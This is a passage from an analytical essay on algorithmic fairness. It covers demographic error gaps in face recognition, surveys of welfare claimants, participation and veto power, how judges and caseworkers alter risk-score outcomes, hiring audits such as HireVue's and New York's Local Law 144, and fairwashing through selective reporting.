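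A large ratio between two groups' error rates may not matter much when both rates are tiny, as they can be when someone unlocks a phone. It matters more when police search a large database with a poor photograph. Even with good photographs, the best system in March 2025 made a false match about once in 15,000 comparisons for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about once in 50 for West African women over 65.

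Some developers have done much better than others. In the database searches described in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), one algorithm raised false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women who could be wrongly matched, but that would explain only a small part of the gap. Another algorithm's false alarm rates stayed within three times its rate for Eastern European women.

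Gender classifiers vary in a similar way. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three on AI-generated faces. Two did worst on Black women, with accuracy between 32.5% and 58.5%, while the third was at least 95.5% accurate for women of every racial group. Buolamwini and Gebru tested different products, and a generated face can be ambiguous, but large gaps are still common and avoidable.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives under-representation in training data as one possible cause of false matches, so better data may narrow the gaps further. The case against police use would then rest entirely on what a correct match lets the police do. Sistah Space, a British charity for Black women who have experienced domestic abuse, objects to the London police's expansion of live face recognition on both grounds. It cites the 34.7% error rate, although that figure is for guessing gender, and official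 reviews in 1999 and 2023 that found the force institutionally racist. Better data would address only the complaint about errors. Some large vendors stopped or paused sales of face recognition to American police in 2020, even though their products had become more accurate.

### Being consulted

People can appear in a dataset without knowing it, so an organisation that wants their views has to ask. The easiest way is to survey the general public. *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services*, a national Australian survey, described an algorithm that lets a government department check "high-risk" groups for welfare overpayments twice as often. The department finds more debts, saves money and checks everyone else less, but people in those groups face more checks even if they have done nothing wrong. This was the most popular of the survey's social-services scenarios,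 with 38.9% support. That figure combines the answers of people who would gain from the policy with those of people who would face the extra checks.

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, tested how well the public can speak for people on benefits. They recruited 3,249 people through Prolific, an online survey platform, in three samples:

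- 987 Americans who matched the population by age, sex and ethnicity, about 20% of them benefit claimants.
- 1,462 people in the UK, 48% of whom received Universal Credit, a benefit for low-income households.
- 800 more Americans, half of them claimants.

In the first survey, participants compared public servants, who take eight weeks to decide a claim, with an AI program that is one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejects 5% to 30% more claims. They rated each of 36 combinations of speed and error from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves, and the rest guessed how the other group would answer. The British survey used 20 similar combinations and paid participants three pence for each guess within five points of the other group's average.

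On average, American participants would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and British participants would accept five points more. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by 5.9 points in the American survey and 5.7 in the British one. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the American survey and 4.2 in the British one. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points in the American survey. In the British survey their guesses were off by 0.9 points, which could be chance. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits before, knew claimants or expected to claim soon were not detectably better at guessing claimants' willingness.

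The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a summary for the public, says that non-claimants overestimate claimants' trust in AI. The surveys measured only whether people would prefer a person or a program to handle a claim, and someone who distrusts the program can still prefer it to an eight-week wait.

The third survey asked participants to choose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants and non-claimants cared about accuracy to a similar degree, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both, and Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have other priorities that non-claimants fail to recognise. The survey could not show whether anyone wanted neither program, because it offered no human alternative. Similarly, a consultation that asks people to choose between two fairness metrics can improve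 the choice of metric, but it gives them no way to say that they oppose the system.

These findings are a reason not to take fairness preferences from the general public. If 20% of a sample are claimants and they score 5.9 points lower than everyone else, the overall average will be 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points from the claimants'. Reporting the groups separately solves that problem, but asking non-claimants to imagine being on benefits does not, even when they are paid to get it right. Dong and colleagues studied speed and accuracy, so their findings apply to fairness metrics only by analogy. But choices such as whether to equalise false positive rates in a fraud model also affect claimants most, and claimants will be a minority in a general survey.

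The differences between the groups are also small compared with those between individuals. In one condition of the British survey, where the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, answers had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, about five times the average gap between claimants and non-claimants. Whether someone is a claimant is therefore a poor guide to what that person wants.

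### Having the power to refuse

Even after a well-run consultation, the owner of the system is free to ignore the answers. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", which means using people's involvement to make a project look more democratic than it is. They point out that much participation in machine learning is work, often unpaid and unnoticed, as when web users prove they are human by labelling pictures that then train a model. They also describe how consultation can be just for show. Some cities require workshops before they approve a building project, but the experts who run them may disregard what residents say.

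Some critics favour "participation as justice", a long-term partnership that benefits both sides. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) says that in such a partnership, communities help to determine "if and how a model should be built". The "if" suggests a practical test of whether the participants could have stopped the project. If they could not, they may still have improved the system, but its owner cannot present their involvement as consent.

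The worry that participation can legitimize a system without giving people power over it is older than machine learning. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) trace it to British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, which claimed legitimacy by governing through local chiefs. They also quote Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that participation without a redistribution of power "allows the powerholders to claim that all sides were considered".

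Birhane and colleagues examine three recent projects, which do very differently on the test. The Data Card Playbook, a set of activities for documenting datasets, gives participants fixed roles and tasks. They can improve the documentation but have little room to question what the data is for. Someone could still use a well-documented dataset to build a system that targets refugees. Masakhane, a network of more than 400 people from over 20 countries, builds translation tools for African languages. Its members vote on meeting agendas and can object to or veto decisions, but they may be unable to stop a company from using their work in its products.

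Māori speakers in New Zealand had the most control. In ten days in 2018, they recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, enough to build speech recognition. They then kept the recordings from outside companies and insisted that any technology built with the data directly benefit Māori people.

The Māori speakers could refuse because they had something the companies wanted. Welfare claimants and criminal defendants rarely have that leverage. The government already has their records, and a claimant who won't deal with the system may lose the benefit. Dong and colleagues mention that people who fear a false accusation of fraud may not apply, but refusing this way costs the claimant money and saves the government money. For systems like these, the power to stop a project has to come from a law, a court or the agency itself. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, could advise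 the city against its welfare-fraud model but could not veto it.

An advisory panel with no veto is not necessarily participation-washing. It can catch a serious mistake, and the agency misleads nobody if it says plainly that the panel only gave advice. The case for a veto is also based more on principle than on results, since Birhane and colleagues accept that the benefits of participation are hard to measure.

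### Who speaks for affected people?

Someone also has to decide who holds a veto, and affected people disagree. Buolamwini and Hassein are both Black technologists, but Buolamwini worked to make software more accurate on Black faces, while Hassein saw no reason to help. Answers in the British survey varied widely, which suggests that a benefits office would meet similar disagreement. If a few objectors can block a system, they may deprive other claimants of faster payments. If blocking it takes a majority, the people it treats worst may be outvoted, because a fraud model may wrongly flag only a small share of claimants.

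The people who take part may not be typical of those they represent. Birhane and colleagues write that invitations to participate usually miss the worst-off, including people who read poorly, have no spare time or don't belong to the right networks, and that the word "community" can hide differences in power. Professional advocates may not fill the gap. Dong and colleagues found that knowing claimants did not noticeably help non-claimants guess claimants' preferences, although they asked about acquaintances, and an experienced welfare adviser might do better. Paying participants and choosing them by lot would help, but neither ensures that the people with most to lose will turn up.

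Elected bodies also have a claim to decide. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation cannot replace democratic institutions, especially when the state uses coercion to enforce the law, as in fraud investigations. Taxpayers have a legitimate interest in how a government spends their money, and people subject to a law don't normally get a veto over its enforcement. If a council has debated a fraud model in public and voted for it, a panel of 15 claimants needs a good reason to overrule the council.

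One such reason is that the majority may be imposing a burden it does not understand. Non-claimants misjudged claimants' preferences even when paid for accuracy, and voters and councillors who have never been on benefits may well do the same. An elected council has the authority to decide but may not know what claimants would accept. It could learn some of this by surveying claimants separately and giving them the option to reject the system. If it published the answers before voting, it would have to defend any decision to go against them.

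The argument from democracy is much weaker for a company that buys hiring software, because nobody elected its managers to act for job applicants. Legislators can restrict what the company does, but where they haven't, an applicant who objects to the software can only decline to apply, which is rarely a realistic option for people who need the work.

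## What happens to a fairness result once people start using the system?

An engineer usually computes a fairness metric before the system has affected anyone, by running the model on past cases with known outcomes. The result describes the model's output, but what happens to people also depends on how officials use the scores and which people end up being scored. Narayanan calls the relationship between an algorithm's statistical properties and real-world outcomes "nebulous" at best.

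A fairness result could go out of date even if officials followed every score. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 40% of honest self-employed claimants and 10% of honest employees. If a third of a group's honest claimants are self-employed, the group's false positive rate is 20%. If layoffs push that share up to two-thirds, the rate rises to 30% with no change to the model. Error rates can also shift when an agency buys a model that the vendor tested somewhere else (the portability trap). In Amsterdam, the bias of a welfare-fraud model reversed direction between testing and a pilot.

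Moving the cut-off has a similar effect. An office short of investigators may raise the score at which it opens a case, and groups that had equal error rates at the old cut-off may have unequal rates at the new one.

### Equal error rates, unequal investigations

Overrides are harder to foresee than either of these changes, because they depend on the habits of particular officials. In an invented example, a welfare office has two groups of 900 honest claimants, A and B, and its fraud model wrongly flags 20% of each. Caseworkers review the flags before any investigation opens, and they cancel half of the wrongful flags in group A but only a fifth in group B. They can also refer people the model didn't flag, and they wrongly refer 2.5% of the unflagged honest claimants in A and 5% in B.

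| Honest claimants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 180 | 180 |
| Flags that caseworkers cancel | 90 | 36 |
| Unflagged people whom caseworkers refer | 18 | 36 |
| Investigated in the end | 108 | 180 |
| Model's false positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Realised false positive rate | 12% | 20% |

If f is the model's false positive rate, c the share of wrongful flags that caseworkers cancel, and a the share of unflagged honest people whom they refer, then

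realised false positive rate = f × (1 − c) + (1 − f) × a

This can happen even if the caseworkers are not prejudiced. Claimants in group A may be easier to reach by phone, so more of them can clear up a misunderstanding. But an honest claimant in B is now 1.67 times as likely to face an investigation as one in A, and the office can still truthfully report that its model has equal false positive rates.

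To bring group B's realised rate down to 12%, the office would need a model with a false positive rate of about 9.3% in B and 20% in A. That model would fail a test for equal error rates. The calculation assumes that caseworkers would treat the new model's flags as they treated the old one's, which they might not.

### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

Something like this happened to bail decisions in Kentucky. Since June 2011, state law has required judges to consider a defendant's risk level, and it recommended that they not demand money bail from anyone rated low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the reform benefited white defendants more than black ones. In the passage that Narayanan quotes, Stevenson attributes this to geography. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed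 urban areas, while black and white defendants in the same county had similar increases in release.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses 142,089 cases from 2011 to 2013 to compare low- and moderate-risk defendants, who became eligible for the recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not, before and after the reform took effect. The recommendation raised the share of defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points among white defendants but only 9.4 points among black defendants. Before the reform, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races had avoided money bail at similar rates.

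Black defendants had higher risk scores on average, so a gap would have appeared even if every judge had followed the recommendations. Albright puts that gap at 3.3 points. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so judges' discretion accounted for most of it.

Like Stevenson, Albright traces the racial difference mainly to which judges responded. When Albright accounts for differences in how each judge responded to the law, the racial difference shrinks by 75% and is no longer statistically significant. One possible explanation is that a recommendation protects an elected judge from political blame if a released defendant commits a crime, and that this protection is weaker in racially mixed counties. But the link between a judge's response and the racial make-up of the defendants is no longer statistically significant once Albright accounts for whether the county is rural, so something else about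 cities may be responsible.

The Kentucky Law Journal's *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* cites both researchers and suggests, among other remedies, "perhaps completely revitalizing the algorithm itself". A new algorithm would do little about a gap between defendants with the same score. An audit of the score would not have predicted this gap either, because the state calculated the scores the same way before and after the law. The main change was the advice attached to them. Albright (2025), a revised version of the paper, estimates that the advice alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

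Virginia's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of non-violent felonies out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared nearly identical people just on either side of the cut-off, where only one side received a recommendation for an alternative to incarceration. Those with the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So judges did pay attention to the score, but they gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people recommended for one.

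Judges departed from the score most clearly for young defendants. The score treats youth as a sign of risk, whereas courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency. After Virginia adopted the tool, defendants under 23 became more likely to be locked up, by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 percentage points. Anyone who tested the score for age disparities would have found a real problem but greatly overestimated its effect.

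Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the racial gap in sentencing changed across the state, although their data could not rule out a moderate increase in black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. The gap widened in the courts that responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges in those courts also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Brandon Garrett and John Monahan's *Judging Risk* likewise found that Virginia judges varied widely in how they used the tool, and that the judges they surveyed disagreed about whether it belonged in sentencing.

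The tool also failed to deliver its main benefit. In the version of their paper published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac report no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Virginia also introduced a separate score for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for the riskiest, but sentences for sex offenders fell on average, which is an example of the ripple effect trap.

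Court records can show that judges treat people with the same score differently, but not whether they would read the score differently if only the defendant's race changed. Ben Green and Yiling Chen examined this more directly in 2019, in online experiments that asked members of the public to predict defendants' risk and showed some of them an algorithm's estimate. When the defendant was black, the estimate had a 25.9% stronger upward influence on participants' predictions, and participants were 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the algorithm did. Their opinions of the algorithm's fairness also had no association with its actual fairness. The participants were not judges and had no real defendant in front of them, so the effect may differ in size in a courtroom.

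### Child-welfare screeners

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, human discretion had the opposite effect. When someone reports a child to the county's welfare agency, staff see a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool and decide whether to investigate the family. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared these decisions with those the tool would have made alone and found that the staff had narrowed the racial gap.

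The county then told the researchers that they had used the wrong dataset, and sent a new one. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues' *Extended Analysis* (2022) gives both sets of results for 2016–18.

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20 points |
| Staff using the tool, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| Tool alone, new data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
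| Staff using the tool, new data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

In the new data, the staff investigated fewer children of both races than the tool alone would have, which by itself could shrink a gap measured in percentage points. But the ratio of Black children's investigation rate to white children's was also lower, at 1.16 under the staff compared with 1.36 under the tool alone.

GroupLens' blog post of the same title (2022) gives an example of how staff did this. One staff member checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, reasoning that a prison term ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If police and courts treated black families more harshly in the past, ignoring old records will tend to narrow the gap, whether or not the staff member is thinking about race.

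A smaller gap is not necessarily better, because an investigation can protect a child as well as distress a family. Stapleton and colleagues could not tell whether the staff or the tool made better decisions. The tool alone was more accurate than the staff in the original data (51.0% to 46.5%) but less accurate in the new data (48.4% to 50.4%). The staff's idea of a correct decision also differed from the one built into the tool.

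The comparison also doesn't show that the tool made the county fairer. Before the county introduced it, staff investigated 50.5% of black children and 42.7% of white children, a gap of 7.8 points, close to the 7.1 points afterwards. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) also found that disparities were much smaller than the tool alone would have produced, but no different from those before its introduction. Others have concluded that the tool did narrow the gap, so the question remains unsettled. Fogliato and De-Arteaga's other finding more clearly supports discretion. When a fault caused the tool to miscalculate some scores, staff overrode the wrong scores more often than the right ones.

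Two randomised trials have since measured the effects of access to a score. The first, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), covered 4,681 child-protection cases and gave workers a score for a random selection of them. Grimon and Mills report 29% fewer hospital admissions for child injuries where workers had the score. Investigations of black children also fell, and racial disparities narrowed among children with low scores. Having the score seems to have corrected the judgement of workers, who may have been relying on stereotypes when they had nothing else to compare a case with. Grimon and Mills caution that results might differ at agencies with different families, or among workers with different training and beliefs.

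*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports the second trial, which covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The trial found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

Human discretion widened a racial gap in Kentucky and kept an existing one from growing in Allegheny, so these results don't support a general rule that people make algorithms fairer or less fair. The effect of discretion may also change over time within one office. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child-abuse hotline, newer workers followed the score more closely than those who had made decisions before it existed. As the longer-serving workers leave, the office's decisions will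 probably move closer to those the tool would make alone, including its disparities.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

A wrong decision does more damage to someone who can't get it reversed. Suppose the invented welfare office stops people's benefits while it investigates them. Half of the wrongly investigated claimants in group A win an appeal within a month, but only a quarter of those in group B do, perhaps because fewer of them can find an adviser. That leaves 54 honest claimants in A (6% of the group's honest claimants) and 135 in B (15%) without benefits for more than a month. An honest claimant in B is now two and a half times as likely as one in A to go without benefits for that long.

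Fairness toolkits don't measure whether the office told people that it suspected them, gave them reasons they could answer, or let them appeal, because the data they use don't record these things. The fairness metrics would stay the same even if the office abolished its appeals process.

Narayanan writes that the fairness community recognises the need for such protections, but has found it much harder to get organisations to adopt them than to get statistical disparities fixed. One reason is that protections cost more as a system grows. An engineer can adjust a model's cut-offs once, for about the same price whether the office has 2,000 claimants or two million, but every appeal needs a person to hear it, and agencies often automate to employ fewer people. According to Narayanan, vendors repeatedly promise full automation and then, when errors emerge, point to fine print that requires a human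 to make the final decision.

These protections have most often been missing where governments use automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud. In the Netherlands, a scandal over one such system brought down the government in 2021. A right of appeal would have given innocent families a way to expose the errors much sooner, though it would not have made the accusations accurate.

### Evaluating systems in use

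Fairness researchers can reply that these are reasons to study systems in use, and that they increasingly do so. Chouldechova, whose formula links error rates to base rates, later co-wrote a 2020 paper with De-Arteaga and Fogliato on how people respond to faulty risk scores. Narayanan wants the field to go further and study the whole organisation that makes the decisions, including its staff and appeals process.

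Such an evaluation needs records that many offices don't keep. For each person, it needs their group membership, the score and any advice attached to it, the official's decision, the reason for any override, and the outcome of any appeal. The quality of these records can change the result, as it did in Allegheny, where the choice between its two datasets reversed the finding on accuracy.

It also needs a comparison. Allegheny's staff look better than the tool alone, but about the same as they did before they had it. The decision to deploy depends mainly on the second comparison, because the alternative to a new system is usually the old way of working. Choosing at random which cases get the score, as in the two child-protection trials, gives the clearest answer. Where an agency won't do that, researchers can compare people just above a cut-off with people just below it, as in Virginia, or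 people the change affected with people it didn't, as in Kentucky.

Outcomes are difficult to measure when the decision itself affects them. If a tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care, a high score can lead to an investigation, which makes foster care more likely. The score can then partly bring about the result that seems to confirm it. Similarly, nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. Grimon and Mills reduced this problem by using hospital records, because a child's injury can come to light whether or not the agency investigated.

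A system also needs more than one evaluation. Virginia's judges appeared to use the scores less over time, so a study of only the first year would have overstated the scores' influence. Studies of small groups also need to run for a long time, especially to detect differences in how often officials override those groups' scores.

Before relying on a model, an agency can run it for a few months and record the scores without showing them to anyone. That would show whether the population has changed since the test data was collected, but not how officials will respond to the scores. To learn that, the agency has to let officials use the scores on real people, some of whom the system may harm. It can limit the harm by starting with a small, randomly chosen share of cases, guaranteeing everyone in the trial a quick appeal, and deciding in advance which results would end the trial.

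## Does fairness work make harmful systems look legitimate?

Job applicants, buyers and legislators rarely see an evaluation like the ones in Virginia or Allegheny County. They are more likely to see a claim on a vendor's website that an outside auditor has checked the product for bias. Critics say such claims win acceptance for systems that don't deserve it. Lockwood (2026) argues in *Equity Bias* that fairness becomes a checkbox that legitimises harmful systems while companies avoid questions about surveillance and democratic accountability.

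Proving that fairness work made a harmful system look legitimate requires evidence that someone used the work to support a claim about the system, that the claim went beyond what the work showed, and that someone accepted the system because of the claim. Acceptance could mean that an employer bought the system, a regulator allowed it, or the people it assesses stopped objecting. The claim's effect on acceptance is the hardest part to prove because it depends on what would have happened without the claim.

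In Lockwood's own example, a misleading claim of fairness didn't get people to accept the system. After England cancelled its school-leaving exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to help set grades. The algorithm's defenders called it fair and objective, but it marked down students from lower-income schools. Students protested, and the government dropped the calculated grades within days.

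### What hiring vendors claimed

The cases in hiring software are better documented. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined the public claims of 18 companies that sold algorithmic tests for screening applicants. The researchers searched each company's website, including its white papers and webinars, in April 2019. Fifteen companies mentioned bias, and seven said something specific about legal compliance or adverse impact, which means a substantially lower selection rate for one group. Only five mentioned validation, and two of those said only that they had done it.

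Some companies made sweeping claims about bias. Knockri called its product unbiased because of its "full spectrum database", and PredictiveHire said that bias in AI is "testable, hence fixable". Raghavan and colleagues suggest that precise mathematical definitions of fairness have paradoxically lent credibility to vague claims like these.

American employment law helps to explain why vendors talked more about bias than validity. Federal guidelines from 1978 require employers to demonstrate a selection test's validity only when the test has an adverse impact. If a vendor adjusts its model until it meets the four-fifths rule, its customers no longer need to prove to a regulator that the test works, and checking validity becomes a business decision. Here, a good fairness result both draws attention away from validity and removes a legal reason to collect evidence of it.

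Customers may still demand that evidence, since they want good employees. Vendors may also have done validation studies that they didn't publish, and Raghavan and colleagues looked only at websites. They stress that many of these companies exist because their founders wanted something fairer than traditional hiring, which has a long record of discrimination. The survey shows that vendors advertised fairness more than validity, but not that the advertising led to sales.

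### HireVue's audit

HireVue, which sells video interviews and automated tests, had more than 700 customers when it published an outside audit in January 2021. The auditor was ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for a book about harmful algorithms. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of one product, a ready-made test for people early in their careers. The software used applicants' recorded answers and their performance in games to score them on eight qualities, such as adaptability and dependability. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

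ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the test could fail them. One problem involved the roughly 5% of videos that the software sent to a human reviewer because they contained too little speech to score. Referral rates differed by ethnic group, largely because minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know." HireVue closed the gap by letting the algorithm score short answers. But candidates whose answers would have gone to a human reviewer now get an automated score, and equal referral rates don't show which serves them better.

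ORCAA acknowledged in its report that its work "was not a comprehensive audit" and that the case it studied is "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. It also accepted HireVue's word on which improvements the company had made. In its press release, HireVue (2021) nevertheless called the case "a representative use case". The release accurately quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but a reader could easily remember only "work as advertised" and forget that the conclusion was limited to fairness and bias.

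The audit did consider validity, in a narrow sense. ORCAA checked whether the software's scores matched those that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, and concluded that they did. This match is weak evidence that high scorers do the job well, because software that imitates reviewers perfectly can't recognise a dependable employee from a video if the reviewers can't.

Narayanan cites HireVue among the vendors that seemed to gain a lot of good publicity from bias audits while escaping any scrutiny of validity. But HireVue's methods did receive some scrutiny. Three months later, the company published a second outside audit, of how it applies the psychology of work to its tests. HireVue (2021) quotes the auditor, Landers Workforce Science, as finding "no weaknesses that critically undermine HireVue's approach". But reviewing how a company builds its tests is different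 from tracking how the people it recommends perform.

HireVue's claim therefore went beyond the audit, though mostly because of one word. But the public reaction is evidence against the idea that the audit made the company look legitimate. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), three technology publications accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit, and many people called it a publicity stunt. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI for bias, said HireVue was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field". HireVue's chief data scientist replied that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use, that this use overlapped substantially with the tests most candidates take, and that anyone could read the report.

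But journalists and auditors don't buy hiring software, and the personnel managers who do may have read only the press release. HireVue's chief executive told Fortune that about 20% of customers used the automated scoring, while the rest had people watch the videos (*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, 2021). Figures showing whether use of automated scoring rose faster among customers who had heard about the audit would be good evidence of whether the audit increased acceptance.

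### New York City's audit law

HireVue chose to have an audit, but since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required one from any employer or employment agency there that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the required calculations. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate if the tool selects candidates, or the share of each group that scores above the median if it scores them. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths rule, to get an impact ratio.

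The law covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 may keep using its tool once it has published the number, although it could still face a discrimination claim under other laws. The law also doesn't require evidence that the tool is valid. A program that picked applicants at random, like the one in the first section's hiring example, would have an expected impact ratio of 1, the best possible result.

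The median can also hide a disparity that the tool causes. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women take a test, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200 scorers, and 150 of them are men, women have a third of men's chance of an interview. The published audit would be correct, but a woman couldn't use it to learn her chances of an interview.

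For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from only 13. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software. An employer with a bad audit result can conclude that the law doesn't apply, so the published audits probably look better than a full set would.

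Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching for audits and found 116, in 44 reports, published up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although almost all of these companies use software to manage applications. The audits had serious defects even when they followed the rules:

- About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and another's test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.
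- The law lets employers pool their data, so an employer can publish an audit that contains few or none of its own applicants. Reports on HireVue tools from JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies seem to repeat some of the same results.
- In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In several, more applicants had missing data than complete data.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could matter. Suppose 100 applicants in an audit are known to belong to one group, the tool selected 40 of them, and the highest group's selection rate is 50%. The group's impact ratio is 0.8. If another 100 applicants are of unknown race and all belong to this group, the tool could have selected anywhere from 40 to 140 of the 200, so the true ratio could be as low as 0.4 or as high as 1.4. If all unknown applicants belong to the group in question, an assumption they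 acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups like the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

The published results were mixed. In the reports that *Null Compliance* collected, 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8, but each report contains many ratios, and Gerchick and colleagues found at least one below 0.8 in 53% of audits. Companies and auditors still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although its public summary didn't report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

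City officials did little to correct this. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which is responsible for the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies.

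The department has since become more aggressive overall. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, a bigger budget, a research and analytics division, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Tougher enforcement would produce more audits, but those audits still wouldn't test validity unless the city council changed the law.

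Local Law 144 comes closer than HireVue's press release to meeting all three parts of the charge. When it took effect, one news outlet said it would make companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist", but the numbers the law requires can't prove that. Employers also need an audit to use a tool legally, but the law doesn't require any particular result, so a regulator will accept even a worthless tool once it has been audited.

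But the law doesn't seem to have made employers keener on these tools. Most large employers have published no audit, so they evidently feel comfortable without one. Some gave up the tools in response to the law, even though nobody was enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Before the law, employers could use these tools without any audit. A weak requirement may therefore have reduced their use somewhat, while making the remaining tools look better tested than they are.

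### Choosing what to report

An auditor can hide a disparity without falsifying any numbers. Gerchick and colleagues mention the risk of "discrimination-hacking", which means selecting the data or the model that gives the best-looking result. The term is based on p-hacking, running many statistical tests and reporting only those that succeed.

The choice of metric alone can make a harmful system look legitimate. Suppose a fraud model clears 95% of group A and 90% of group B. The ratio of clearance rates is about 0.95, well above the four-fifths threshold. But the model flags 5% of A and 10% of B, so people in B are twice as likely to come under suspicion. Both comparisons are accurate, so the office using the model can publish whichever it prefers.

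Combining groups or employers can have the same effect. Imagine ten employers who use the same tool, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants. At nine of them, the tool selects 50 men and 50 women. At the tenth, it selects 50 men and 25 women, a ratio of 0.5. In the pooled data, the tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 475 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.95. All ten employers, including the tenth, can publish the pooled ratio.

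A company can also use chance to get a favorable audit result. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 40% for one group and 30% for another, a ratio of 0.75. An audit with 200 applicants from each group will give a ratio above 0.8 about a third of the time, through sampling error alone. If the company can choose among five separate periods of data, the chance that at least one looks acceptable is about 85%. Reporting every period, or fixing the period in advance, would remove this advantage.

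### A fair explanation for an unfair model

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed how a company could publish a misleading explanation of its model, whereas selective reporting at least describes the real one. Many commercial models are too complicated for people to follow, so a company may offer a simpler set of rules that imitates the model's decisions. People usually judge such an explanation by its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the model. Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program that searches for short rule lists with high fidelity that treat groups more equally than the model does. They tested it on census income data and ProPublica's COMPAS data, and found explanations that imitated the models closely while looking considerably fairer.

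Suppose a bank's model approves 540 of 900 applicants from a majority group (60%) and 40 of 100 from a minority group (40%). The rules published to explain the model agree with it about everyone except 20 minority applicants, whom the model rejects and the rules would approve. Under the rules, both groups have an approval rate of 60%. The rules therefore have a fidelity of 98% but hide the model's gap of 20 percentage points between the groups.

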